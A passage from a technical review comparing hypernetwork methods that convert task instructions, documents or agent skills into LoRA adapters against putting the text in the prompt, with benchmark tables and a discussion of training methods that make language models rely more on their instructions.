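The small gap suggests that P3 inputs reveal much of what the model needs. The tasks are multiple-choice, and guessing would average about 44%, so the model without prompts improved on guessing by two-thirds as much as the prompted model did. The clearest case is choosing the right ending for a short story, where accuracy was 88.8% without a prompt and 96.9% with one. The input there is a story followed by two endings, so the task hardly needs explaining.

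A prompt can also fail to help because the task is too hard. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy was 52.5% without the prompt and 51.7% with it. Guessing would give 50%, so we can't tell from these scores whether the input alone revealed the task.

Two tasks account for three-quarters of the total difference:

| Task | No prompt | Prompt through HINT's hypernetwork only | Prompt as text |
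|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 56.5% | 77.2% | 81.2% |
| COPA: which is the likelier cause or effect? | 66.3% | 71.0% | 89.1% |

HINT recovered 84% of the prompt's benefit on RTE but only 21% on COPA, so an average can hide large differences in how much of each task's instruction gets through.

Results on P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions also can't be compared directly. On P3, the model only has to rank the given options, so it can't lose points for an answer in the wrong form. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the model writes its own answer, and without the definition, the input often doesn't show which labels are allowed. This accounts for some of the much larger gap on Super-NaturalInstructions.

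### Training generated weights against a target

Two systems from 2024 came closer to the scores of models that get the instruction as text. Both add a penalty to the usual loss for differences between the generated adapters and adapters already trained in the ordinary way.

TAGI, the system in *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning*, generates LoRAs of rank 32 and learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher model that gets the instruction as text. The instruction also reaches the main model outside the generated weights, because every layer of the encoder can attend to the encoded instruction, and TAGI passes it to the decoder as HINT does. Given only task definitions as instructions, TAGI scored 48.4 at 3 billion parameters and 52.3 at 11 billion, compared with 48.0 and 53.6 for models given the instructions as text.

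In *HyperLoRA*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2024) keep the main model frozen and give it only the input. A hypernetwork turns the definition and two worked examples into a LoRA of rank 16. The hypernetwork is first trained on 83 instruction-following tasks instead of web text, with a penalty on the distance between its LoRA and one already optimised for the task. Without that penalty, it fit the training data poorly. The penalty also makes the hypernetwork less likely to produce the same output for every task.

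These are the results for models with about 3 billion parameters:

| System | Text supplied | Did the main model also get the encoded text? | ROUGE-L | Same text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINT, weights only | Definition | No | 32.1 | 48.9 |
| HyperT5 | Definition | No | 38.9 | 46.6 |
| HINT | Definition | Yes | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| TAGI | Definition | Yes | 48.4 | 48.0 |
| HyperT5, prefixes | Definition and two examples | No | 48.6 | 54.3 |
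| HyperLoRA | Definition and two examples | No | 52.8 | 54.0 |
| HINT | Definition and two examples | Yes | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| TAGI | Definition and two examples | Yes | 56.3 | 54.0 |

HyperLoRA is the best evidence in this group that weights alone can carry most of what a model needs, since it comes within 1.2 points of text. But it received extra training on 83 tasks, which the text baseline did not. Lv and colleagues also chose its worked examples with a gradient-based method, which raised their smaller model's score from 46.0 to 47.3, compared with 47.6 for text. Because HyperLoRA always received examples in these tests, the results don't show how well it would transmit a definition without them.

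On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Lv and colleagues gave the hypernetwork five worked examples per task. Exact-match accuracy was 35.8%, compared with 37.5% when the examples were in the prompt and 27.0% without them. With Llama-2-7B as the main model, accuracy was 41.4% with the generated weights and 41.2% with the examples in the prompt.

Whether TAGI outperforms text instructions depends on the baseline. It beats an ordinary model that scored 48.0 and 54.0 in the two settings, but Ivison and colleagues trained the same kind of model to 48.9 and 56.6, slightly above TAGI in both.

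### Does separate encoding generalise better?

Lou and colleagues write in their survey that encoding the instruction and input separately achieves "stronger generalization compared with the flatten-and-concatenation approach", in which both go into one text. They cite Ye and Ren, and Deb and colleagues, but the systems in both papers also kept the instruction in the main model's text. The cited comparisons therefore test whether adding a hypernetwork to concatenation helps, and can't show that replacing concatenation with a hypernetwork does better.

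The experiments that do remove the text suggest the opposite. HINT, HyperT5 and HyperLoRA all scored below their text baselines on Super-NaturalInstructions, and TAGI's small lead disappears against the stronger baseline. The survey cites HINT only for its efficiency. It would be fairer to say, from the evidence up to 2024, that a well-trained hypernetwork can generalise nearly as well as concatenation, particularly if the main model can also access the encoded instruction in some other way.

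### Comparisons from 2026

*LatentSkill* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It converts agent skills, which are texts describing how to carry out a kind of task, into LoRAs. The main model is a frozen Qwen3-8B. The hypernetwork, which has SHINE's architecture, trains first on about 171,000 skill documents and then on 737 demonstrations by OpenAI's o3.

The main test was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. With the skill supplied as generated weights, the agent succeeded in 74.3% of episodes on the "seen" test set and 69.4% on the "unseen" one. With the same skill in the untrained model's prompt, it succeeded in 52.9% and 56.0%. Using generated weights also cut prompt tokens per step by almost two-thirds.

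The two agents had the same text, but only the hypernetwork had learned from o3's demonstrations. *LatentSkill* includes controls for this. Full fine-tuning on the demonstrations, with the skill still in the prompt, reached 53.6% and 51.5%, and one shared LoRA reached 45.0% and 47.8%. So the demonstrations alone don't explain the lead, and generating weights seems to have been a better way to learn from them.

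It is less clear how much of the written skill got through. The demonstrations covered only eight skills, five of them for ALFWorld, and the tests appear to use the same ones. A hypernetwork could have learned to recognise the eight documents and associate each with what it learned from o3, without using most of their content. A fair test of whether it uses the text would need skills absent from the demonstrations.

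The newest direct comparison, from October 2026, favours the prompt. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, generate LoRAs from documents for a frozen Qwen3-4B, which then has to answer questions without the document. Their system, CLIK, has the same kind of training target as Doc-to-LoRA, which they retrained on the same data along with SHINE. Averaged over six question-answering datasets, the F1 scores were:

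| How the model got the document | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 16.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 13.6 |
| SHINE | 21.2 |
| CLIK | 30.0 |
| In the prompt | 50.4 |

CLIK recovered 39% of the document's benefit, by the calculation used for HINT. Documents are a harder case than most task instructions because a question may concern any one of many facts.

Doc-to-LoRA's F1 score fell below the no-document baseline because its answers were too long. On SQuAD, its answers contained 79% of the words in the reference answers, but only 20% of the words it wrote appeared in the reference answers, even though the prompt had told the model to output only the answer. On another dataset, ROPES, the model without a document scored 35.6, and adding Doc-to-LoRA's weights reduced this to 12.1 for the same reason. The generated weights had made the model worse at following an instruction that was still in its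 prompt. None of the hypernetworks had trained with such a format instruction, which probably contributed.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a test that depends less on answer length. They made pairs of documents that differed in one invented fact, such as a name, and asked the same question about both. CLIK gave the right answer for its document 72.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% when the document was in the prompt and 0.4% with no document. It got both documents in a pair right 56.3% of the time, compared with 88.6% when they were in the prompt. So the weights did transmit specific details, though much less reliably than the prompt did.

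Much of a generated LoRA may be the same regardless of the text. Zhong and colleagues built a version of CLIK in which all documents share most of the adapter and the hypernetwork generates only 1.5 million numbers per document instead of 21.2 million. Its average F1 was 26.4, only 3.6 points lower than the full version's. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, found that LoRAs from SHINE and Doc-to-LoRA point in much more similar directions across documents than LoRAs fine-tuned on each document, which are nearly orthogonal. The shared part may still be useful, since it could help the main model to answer from its weights at all. But the size of a generated adapter is a poor guide to how much of the text is in it.

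### What weight generation saves

HINT did no better than ordinary shared adapters when the main model had the P3 prompt as text. Ivison and colleagues therefore concluded that the hypernetwork is mainly useful for reducing the compute needed to run the model and for adding worked examples with little extra compute.

HINT processes the instruction only once per task, so it saves nothing on a single input, and with more inputs the saving depends on how long the instruction is compared with the input. In Super-NaturalInstructions, the median instruction has 69 tokens, the median input has 44, and the median for the two together is 133 (medians don't add up exactly). For 100 inputs, a model that gets the instruction as text with each input processes about 13,300 tokens, while HINT processes 69 + 100 × 44 ≈ 4,470, about a third as many. In P3, the medians are 24 tokens for the prompt, 81 for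 the input and 103 for the two together, so HINT processes about 8,100 tokens instead of 10,300, a saving of about a fifth.

Worked examples strengthen the case for HINT, because it can add them with almost no extra computation. The 3-billion-parameter HINT with two examples scored 53.2 and used about 40% as much computation as the text model with only a definition, which scored 48.9. The advantage is less clear at the largest size. An 11-billion-parameter HINT with examples scored 56.4, while the 3-billion-parameter text model with examples scored 56.6 and used only slightly more computation.

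Less computation doesn't always mean less time, however. On a graphics processor, the text model was still faster for short inputs.

The argument is also weaker for decoder-only models such as Llama and Qwen. T5's encoder lets every token attend to every other, so its representation of the instruction changes with each input and the model has to recompute it. In a decoder-only model, each token attends only to earlier ones, so if the instruction comes first, the model can process it once and reuse the results (the key-value cache) for all later inputs. Ivison and colleagues acknowledged this, but the decoder-only models they tested, GPT-2 and OPT, did worse than HINT.

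Zhong and colleagues compared CLIK with this kind of caching on documents of 2,048 tokens:

| | Cached document | CLIK |
|---|---|---|
| One-time processing per document | 182 ms | 427 ms |
| Wait for the first token of each answer | 3.7 ms | 3.5 ms |
| Storage per document | 288 MiB | 40.5 MiB |
| Output speed with 32 documents at once | 5,200 tokens/s | 8,300 tokens/s |
| Average F1 | 50.4 | 30.0 |

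With caching, the model doesn't reread the document for each question, so the wait is about the same as with CLIK. CLIK still saves memory, which also saves some time when many documents are in use at once.

For a typical task instruction, even that saving disappears. CLIK's adapter takes as much space as the cache for 288 tokens, however long the text is. An instruction of 69 tokens would need a cache of about 10 MiB, a quarter of the adapter's size. Unless the instruction is several times longer or the adapter is much smaller, keeping the text takes less space and is more accurate.

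## Does changing the description change what the generated weights do?

Changing the description does change what the generated weights do, but for familiar kinds of language task the right description seems to add little. Text-to-LoRA generates a LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B-Instruct from a short task description, and it scores lower when the description doesn't fit the task. However, a single adapter used for every task achieves about nine-tenths of its improvement over the unadapted model. Systems that turn documents or agent skills into weights provide a stricter test, because the text they convert often contains information the model can't infer from its prompt.

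### What a shared adapter already achieves

Charakorn and colleagues present Text-to-LoRA as a way to adapt a model to unseen tasks from their descriptions alone. *LoRA Adapters On Tap* reports Text-to-LoRA's average accuracy on ten benchmarks. In *Zhyper*, Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025) later reran Text-to-LoRA and the shared adapter to compare them with their own system.

| Adapter added to Mistral-7B-Instruct | Eight benchmarks, original | Eight benchmarks, rerun | Ten benchmarks, original | Ten benchmarks, rerun |
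|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 60.0 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 71.9 | 71.1 | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| Generated by Text-to-LoRA | 73.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| Trained on the benchmark's own task | 75.8 | 75.9 | not reported | not reported |

The eight benchmarks leave out GSM8K (maths problems) and HumanEval (programming). The rerun uses rank-8 adapters and copies the unadapted model's scores from the original. The rerun's eight-benchmark averages are calculated here from the individual scores, as is the 65.6, which Abdalla and colleagues print as 65.4.

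The shared adapter learned from the same 479 training tasks as Text-to-LoRA. Its share of Text-to-LoRA's gain in the first column is

(71.9 − 60.0) / (73.9 − 60.0) = 11.9 / 13.9 ≈ 86%

In the other three columns the share is 88–93%. So most of the improvement doesn't depend on weights that vary with the description. It probably comes from practice with short questions and the expected answer formats, which helps on all of these benchmarks.

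The remaining lead is between 0.8 and 2.0 points. Abdalla and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Text-to-LoRA, the shared adapter and their own system, but a test on ten benchmarks could easily miss a real difference of one point. Text-to-LoRA scored higher than the shared adapter on eight of the ten. It also led when both adapters were larger, by 2.6 points at rank 16 and 1.5 at rank 32, so a small benefit is plausible. However, about a third of the rank-8 lead comes from HumanEval, where the 3.7-point difference is six programming problems. Rank mattered more than the description, since the shared adapter lost 2.8 points between rank 8 and rank 32.

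The benefit could have been larger. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most likely continuation of a passage, an adapter trained on that task scored 87.9 in the rerun. The shared adapter scored 63.4 and Text-to-LoRA 63.1, so generating weights from the description closed none of the gap. The specialised adapter may have learned patterns in HellaSwag's answer options that no ordinary description of the task would include.

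The same comparison includes Hyperdecoders (Ivison and Peters, 2022), a hypernetwork that generates a new adapter from each input and doesn't use descriptions. It averaged 67.3 on the ten benchmarks, between Text-to-LoRA's scores in the rerun and in the original. On these benchmarks, generating weights from the input worked about as well as generating them from the description.

This is unsurprising given what the descriptions contain. The description that *LoRA Adapters On Tap* reproduces for maths problems instructs the model to read each scenario carefully and work through the data to the final outcome. A model given a maths problem hardly needs that instruction. In the terms used earlier, the input nearly determines the task, so I(Y; I | X) is close to zero and a description can't help much.

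Even Text-to-LoRA's small lead may come from having a description rather than from turning it into weights. Adding the description to the unadapted model's prompt raised its ten-benchmark average from 55.8 to 60.6, without any change in weights. Abdalla and colleagues did not try the shared adapter with the description in the prompt, so we can't tell whether turning the description into weights helped.

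### Descriptions that don't fit the task

These averages show how little the description was needed, but they don't measure how much Text-to-LoRA depends on it. A hypernetwork could match a shared adapter when given the right description and still fail badly when given a wrong one.

Charakorn and colleagues tested this by changing the descriptions they gave to the finished hypernetwork. On their conference poster, they divide the descriptions into "aligned" and "unaligned" and report that the unaligned ones led to lower benchmark scores, though the poster doesn't give the scores. They take the drop as a sign that Text-to-LoRA generates specialised adapters.

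Any real drop in score with a wrong description rules out a generator that produces the same weights for every description. On the eight benchmarks, a fall from 73.9 to about 72 would mean that a wrong description removes no more than the advantage over a shared adapter, while a fall to 60 would mean that it removes the whole benefit of adaptation. If the weights fully determined the task, the score should fall well below 60, because a model with weights for sentiment classification would answer a maths problem with "positive" or "negative" and get almost nothing right.

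Weak evidence suggests that the drop is small. According to SourcePulse's *text-to-lora by SakanaAI*, a summary of the project's code repository, Text-to-LoRA can generate "reasonable LoRAs from random descriptions". This remark is second-hand and comes without a score, but it is consistent with the poster. If most of a generated adapter's benefit is generic, an adapter from a random description could keep most of that benefit and still do worse than one from a fitting description.

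*ORAL* uses random embeddings, which is a different test from using random descriptions. A random vector may be unlike anything the generator received in training, whereas even an irrelevant sentence has the embedding of ordinary text. A generator could therefore fail on random vectors and still generate weights that behave alike for most real descriptions.

A mild drop could also occur if the model ignores what the description asks for. For example, the hypernetwork might have learned two useful adapters, one for multiple-choice questions and one for free-form answers, and choose between them by the description's style. A wrong description would then sometimes lead it to choose the less suitable adapter, which would lower the score. The model would still answer the question in its prompt, and no change to the description could make it do another task.

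### Reworded descriptions and clusters

The Decoder reports that clear, task-focused descriptions gave results close to those of specialised adapters, while vague ones lowered performance. In its example, a GSM8K problem about counting sheep, the unadapted model and a LoRA generated from a poor description got the answer wrong, while LoRAs generated from descriptions that fitted the task got it right. *LoRA Adapters On Tap* adds that phrasing can change the style of adaptation, for instance by putting more emphasis on reasoning or on format.

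These examples are not swap tests, because the correct answer is the same whichever description the hypernetwork receives. Different adapters will often produce different written steps, as two fine-tuning runs would, and a single problem can't show whether the difference matches what the description requested. A test of style would need descriptions that ask for recognisably different things, such as only the number in one and numbered steps in another. Researchers could then count how often the output matched the requested format over a few hundred problems.

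If the descriptions mean the same thing, such differences only show sensitivity to wording, which Text-to-LoRA's training should reduce. Abdalla and colleagues explain that each of the 479 training datasets came with 128 descriptions, so the hypernetwork had to produce useful weights from many wordings of the same task. In their rerun, they used three descriptions for each benchmark but report only the average, which hides any sensitivity to wording that remained.

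Charakorn and colleagues also plot the hypernetwork's activations using t-SNE, a method designed to show high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. They read the plot as evidence that the generated LoRAs are tailored to specific tasks.

A hypernetwork could produce clusters like these without having learned what any task requires. The embedding model that Text-to-LoRA uses already gives similar vectors to descriptions of the same task, so the hypernetwork would only need to preserve that similarity. t-SNE also doesn't preserve scale, so the plot could show two well-separated groups even if the two tasks' adapters differed by only a thousandth of their size. Like a linear probe, the plot doesn't test the main model's outputs.

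### When the text works as a label

Abdalla and colleagues ran a control that comes closer to the question, although their aim was to make Text-to-LoRA smaller. Their system, Zhyper, learns one pair of LoRA matrices, A and B, for all tasks. The hypernetwork generates only a short vector z that goes between them:

W becomes W + B diag(z) A

diag(z) is a matrix with the entries of z on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If every entry of z is 1, this is an ordinary shared LoRA. Changing an entry strengthens, weakens or reverses one of the LoRA's directions. At rank 8, z has eight entries for each adapted matrix. Mistral-7B has 64 such matrices, so a description controls 512 numbers, compared with 3.4 million in Text-to-LoRA.

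On the ten benchmarks, Zhyper averaged 65.9, 0.8 points below Text-to-LoRA and 0.3 above the shared adapter. The description had lost almost all of its control over the weights, but the score barely changed, so that control made little difference on benchmarks like these.

Abdalla and colleagues also applied Zhyper to cultural knowledge. They collected questions and highly rated answers from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman and r/askmexico, covering 14 countries. They had GPT-4.1-mini write descriptions of each nationality and added commands such as "Think like someone from Argentina." They tested the models on CulturalBench, which has 1,696 questions about 45 countries. In the easy version, the model picks one of four options. In the hard version, it judges each option true or false and has to get all four right.

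In one variant, the hypernetwork received an arbitrary label for each country instead of text. The label was a vector of zeros with a single 1 in that country's position. The scores below are percentages, with easy questions first and hard questions second.

| System | Countries in training | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 58.6 / 35.0 | 53.9 / 30.5 |
| Description in the prompt | 64.1 / 34.1 | 62.9 / 31.5 |
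| Shared adapter | 66.2 / 28.3 | 64.9 / 29.1 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 65.9 / 34.4 | 63.6 / 32.1 |
| Zhyper with descriptions | 70.2 / 40.4 | 67.8 / 36.3 |
| Zhyper with arbitrary labels | 70.3 / 40.6 | not possible |

For countries in training, the label worked as well as the description. The hypernetwork needed only an identifier for the country, without details about Argentinian humour or French directness. In a repeat of the experiment with whole regions, the label did better than the description on the hard questions in all five training regions.

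Labels can't help with a new country, but Zhyper still beat the shared adapter on new countries by 2.9 points on easy questions and 7.2 on hard ones. Some of this may reflect the content of the descriptions. But Text-to-LoRA, which also generates its adapters from descriptions, did slightly worse than the shared adapter on the easy questions, so having the text was not enough by itself. Zhyper may have learned more from the Reddit data because of its architecture. The main experiments don't test Zhyper with the wrong country's description, which would help separate the two explanations.

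Even then, CulturalBench would be a poor swap test. One of its questions is about common practice in Korean dining etiquette. Because the country is named in the question, the correct answer is the same whether the weights come from a description of Koreans or of Germans. A suitable question, such as "What do people usually eat for breakfast?", would leave out the country, so that the description would have to supply it. Abdalla and colleagues use preferred food as the example to explain their system.

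Text-to-LoRA may also lose details when it condenses a description into one vector. *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that answer requests about audio recordings. One hypernetwork received a single embedding of the instruction, as in Text-to-LoRA, and another received information about each token in the instruction. Both did well on tasks like those in training, where the single embedding sometimes did slightly better.

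The difference appeared on compositional tasks. With the model Kimi-Audio, the single-embedding version averaged 90.99, the shared adapter 92.02 and the token-level version 98.35. A summary vector is good enough to recognise a familiar task, but a new combination of requests may depend on details that the summary has lost. This is better evidence than the ten Mistral benchmarks that the content of an instruction can matter to a weight generator, because the shared adapter did nearly as well on those benchmarks but not here. However, these scores all come from tests with correct instructions, so they don't show what happens when the instruction changes and the recording stays the same.

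### Why documents and skills are a stricter test

A document can contain facts that the main model has no other way to know, such as the invented facts in Zhong and colleagues' paired documents. A generator that produced the same weights for every text would do reasonably well on Mistral's benchmarks but fail on those facts.

Their experiment also comes closest to a swap test of generated weights, because only the text given to the hypernetwork changed. The model was right about both documents in over half of the pairs, so a hypernetwork can make a model's output follow a change in the text. However, the hypernetwork only had to convey a fact for the model to repeat, not an instruction for it to carry out.

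Skills lie between the two. A skill is a written procedure for a kind of task, which may include facts, commands and rules of conduct. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Skills*, turn such documents into LoRAs with SHINE's architecture. The main model stays frozen and gets the task as text, but not the skill. After SHINE's general pretraining, they train the hypernetwork in three further stages:

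1. The hypernetwork converts each of about 101,000 skills into a LoRA, and the main model has to reproduce the skill's text from a fixed prompt.
2. The main model has to solve tasks with the generated LoRA. A teacher model wrote the solutions, and it had to use a specific part of the skill or combine several parts.
3. The main model learns from longer demonstrations in OpenCode, a coding tool in which it inspects files, edits code and checks the results.

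The first stage resembles a swap test in form, because the prompt never changes and only the generated weights identify the skill. On all three models Zhao and colleagues used, this stage improved reconstruction of skills held out from training. The weights must therefore contain something specific to each new skill. As with SHINE, though, a model that can recite a procedure may not follow it.

They also address the problem that a decisive instruction may be only a few tokens long. In an ordinary loss, each token counts equally, so a 20-token rule in a skill of 1,000 tokens contributes 2%. Zhao and colleagues mark the passages that contain code, procedural steps or behavioural instructions, average the loss separately for each type, and add the result to the ordinary loss:

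L = (1 − β) × L_recon + β × L_reweight

L_recon is the average loss over the whole skill, and L_reweight is the weighted average over the three types of passage. Suppose β is ½, the three types have equal weight, and the rule is the skill's only behavioural instruction. Its share of the total then rises from 2% to

½ × 0.02 + ½ × ⅓ ≈ 18%

Training now penalizes the hypernetwork much more for leaving out the rule. This strengthens the incentive to encode the instruction, but training still rewards reproducing the rule's words.

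Zhao and colleagues tested whether the skills helped on ALFWorld, the household simulation that *LatentSkill* also used, and on SkillEval, where each task requires one, two or three skills. ALFWorld scores are success rates in percent.

| Main model | ALFWorld, skill in the prompt | ALFWorld, skill as weights | SkillEval, skill in the prompt | SkillEval, skill as weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9 | 93.4 | 42.5 | 48.9 |
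| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.5 | 90.2 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.5 | 95.3 | 61.0 | 63.1 |

The very large gain for Qwen3.5-4B on ALFWorld is weak evidence of how well the weights transmit a skill. That model did worse on average with the skill in its prompt than with no skill, so almost any useful training could have beaten the prompted baseline. The adapted models had also learned from demonstrations of skill use, unlike the prompted ones. The generated weights had a much smaller lead on SkillEval, and no lead there for Qwen3.5-4B.

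Zhao and colleagues compared their system with four alternatives on both benchmarks: no skill, the skill in the prompt, SHINE without the extra training, and a shared LoRA trained in the ordinary way. Their system had the best ALFWorld average on every model. None of these baselines gives the agent a skill meant for a different task. *LatentSkill*'s lead over the shared LoRA can't replace that test, since recognising a few familiar skills could explain it.

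A wrong-skill test would be simple to run on ALFWorld because its tasks fall into six types. Researchers could ask the agent for a clean mug but generate the weights from the skill for heating things. If the agent still washed the mug as reliably as before, the weights would mostly contain general competence at household tasks, and the written request would determine what the agent did. If it took the mug to the microwave first, the weights would control the procedure. The ideal behaviour is less obvious than in an ordinary swap test because the request and the skill conflict. To avoid this, the two skills could describe different acceptable ways to clean a mug, and researchers could check which one the agent used.

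*vSFT* claims that one advantage of generated LoRAs is that people can store and edit them as ordinary language and produce the weights only when needed. Editing the text is useful only if the model's behaviour changes to match the edit. The system updates an agent's weights from a supervisor's comments on its work, which makes it a good setting for testing this. The agent has just acted without the comment, so its earlier attempt shows what it does by default. But a second attempt may succeed by luck, or because almost any update helps. Showing that the comment's content matters requires comparing its effect with that of a comment about some other mistake.

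## What other methods make a model depend on its instruction?

Researchers can also make an ordinary model depend more on its instruction, without a second network, by changing the training data, the training objective, the reward, or how the model chooses each word. Several of these changes penalize the model for ignoring its instruction, which a hypernetwork alone does not. But the main experiments report ordinary scores rather than full instruction-swap tests, so the evidence that the models rely more on their instructions is mostly indirect.

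### Several instructions for the same input

Most instruction-tuning collections pair each instruction with many inputs. *MUFFIN* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead pairs each input with many instructions. Its dataset has 68,014 examples but only 1,463 inputs, or about 46 instructions per input. ChatGPT wrote some of the instructions by listing features of an input, such as its length or intent, and inventing tasks based on each feature. GPT-4 also picked suitable human-written instructions for each input from Super-NaturalInstructions. ChatGPT then wrote the answers.

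This raises I(Y; I | X) directly. If 46 instructions are equally likely for an input and each requires a different output, reading the instruction reduces the expected loss by ln 46, or 3.8 nats. With two instructions, as in the French review example, the reduction is 0.69 nats. Nearly all the invented instructions also occur with only one input, so a model can't learn them as labels for familiar tasks.

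On the 119 unseen tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on MUFFIN scored 42.6 on ROUGE-L. Training on the best of eight rival datasets gave 41.4, and training on the human-written training tasks gave 43.3. At 11 billion parameters, MUFFIN gave 48.3, compared with 46.4 for the best rival and 47.8 for the human-written tasks.

Lou and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. They built one dataset from 681 inputs with 5 to 50 tasks each and another from 681 human-written tasks with 5 to 50 inputs each, and had ChatGPT write the answers for both. The model trained on many tasks per input did consistently better. But it also saw up to 34,000 different instructions, while the other saw 681, so its advantage could come from sharing inputs or from seeing more instructions. Giving each of those instructions its own input would separate the two explanations.

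MUFFIN cost $571 in fees for the two models. Its bigger drawback is quality, since only 72.5% of 200 sampled examples had a valid instruction, a suitable input and a correct answer. Models trained on a mixture of MUFFIN and human-written tasks did worse than models trained on MUFFIN alone.

The clearest evidence that sharing inputs across tasks helps comes from the robot benchmark LIBERO Goal. Ordinary training on scenes that each had several tasks was enough to make a policy use its instructions.

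### Predicting the instruction from the answer

*Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to produce the instruction from the input and an answer, a method called flipped learning. At test time, the model tries each permitted answer and chooses the one that makes the actual instruction most probable. LangForce later used a related idea for robots.

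The method relies on Bayes' rule:

P(answer | instruction, input) ∝ P(instruction | input, answer) × P(answer | input)

The last factor is how likely each answer is given the input alone. Ye and colleagues treat it as equal for all permitted answers, so it doesn't affect which one the model chooses. A habit of answering "positive" to every restaurant review therefore can't decide the answer by itself.

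A model trained with flipped learning can also take a shortcut. If every review in training comes with a sentiment question, the model can predict the question from the review and ignore the answer. Ye and colleagues found that their model did ignore whether the answer fitted the input, so they added a second loss that penalises the model for giving the instruction a high probability when the answer is wrong.

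A model that ignores the answer gives a token of the instruction the same probability, q, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the two losses have equal weight, their sum for that token is −ln q − ln(1 − q), which is never below 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats. A model that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones can bring the sum close to zero.

For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained another 3-billion-parameter model in the usual direction, on the same 20 datasets and for the same number of steps. Flipped learning averaged 48.57% accuracy on 14 unseen tasks, compared with 43.75% for the usual direction. It did especially well with unfamiliar labels, such as "agree" and "disagree" in place of "yes" and "no". Adding the second loss to ordinary training made classification worse, so that loss alone doesn't explain the gain.

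These gains could come from better handling of labels rather than greater use of the instructions, and Ye and colleagues did not run a swap test. The method also needs a list of possible answers, must score the instruction once for each, and requires the instruction to be separable from the input, so it is a poor fit for open-ended writing.

### Contrastive training can reward the wrong thing

Contrastive training pulls a model's internal representations of some examples together and pushes others apart. Whether this makes the model rely more on its instruction depends on which examples are pushed apart.

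Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, trained a model to represent two examples similarly if they had the same input and answer but paraphrased instructions, and differently if they had the same instruction but different inputs and answers. When words in the test instructions were replaced with similar ones, average accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 63.1% after ordinary training on the same data. When the test instructions were paraphrased, it was 69.4%, compared with 67.9%.

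This reduces sensitivity to wording, as intended. But a model could satisfy the contrastive loss perfectly without using its instruction, because its representations of the two paraphrased examples would be identical and it could distinguish the other examples by their inputs. Only the ordinary prediction loss, which Yan and colleagues kept, trains the model to use the instruction.

They also tried pushing apart examples from different tasks, but this helped little because the model already represented them differently. Those examples presumably differed in their inputs as well as their instructions, so the inputs alone could explain the difference. To train a model to rely on its instruction, the pairs pushed apart should have the same input but different instructions.

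### Preference pairs that trade places

Preference training uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In an ordinary pair, the preferred response may be better written, so a model can learn to favour it without using the instruction.

The remedy is to add a second instruction under which the preference reverses. Suppose one instruction asks for at most 50 words and the other for at least 100. A 40-word response should win under the first, and a 120-word response under the second. If a model's scores ignore the instruction and favour the short response by a margin m, the average loss over the two cases is

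½ × [−ln σ(m) − ln σ(−m)] ≥ ln 2

where σ is the sigmoid. The loss can't fall below 0.69 nats, whatever m is. A model that uses the instruction can bring it close to zero.

*IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to use preferences over instructions as well as responses. It reports improvements over DPO of 2.18% on familiar kinds of data and 2.83% on unfamiliar kinds.

*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version that also covers instructions whose acceptable responses overlap. A language model changes one requirement at a time, and programs check which responses satisfy the old instruction, the new one or both. A model can satisfy some of the resulting pairs without using the instruction. If one instruction asks for at most 100 words and the other for at least 80, a model that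 always writes 90 words satisfies both. The pairs that rule this out are still those in which the preferred and rejected responses swap when the instruction changes.

Li and colleagues tested their models on benchmarks that included 200 instructions with a changed requirement. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which each model met every requirement. All the trained models used DPO with 12,000 pairs. Each of the "ordinary pairs" consists of a passing and a failing response to the same instruction.

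| Model and training | Changed instructions | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 42.5 | 26.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary pairs | 51.0 | 24.8 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Li and colleagues' pairs | 54.0 | 34.9 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 49.0 | 22.5 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary pairs | 57.5 | 23.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues' pairs | 66.5 | 34.4 | 57.2 |

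The test on changed instructions is the closest these studies come to a swap test, but it scores only the changed version. A swap test would count how often a model satisfied both the original instruction and the changed one. With 200 items, the three-point lead over ordinary pairs for Qwen could be due to chance. The larger gains on FollowBench, which also includes requirements that programs can't check, are better evidence that the method works.

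Most of the work is in building the pairs, which requires a strong language model to alter the instructions and write a program to check each requirement.

A model trained this way may still be unable to identify the right instruction when asked. *Suri* (2024) trained a model on examples that each had one response and two instructions, one correct and one wrong. When asked which of two instructions a text answered, every model tested, including this one, always chose the first. This result reflects the models' bias towards the first option more than their reliance on instructions, which is a reason to test models' outputs instead of asking them.

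### Rewards for requirements a program can check

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, rewarded the model for meeting requirements that a program can check. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the average for that prompt.

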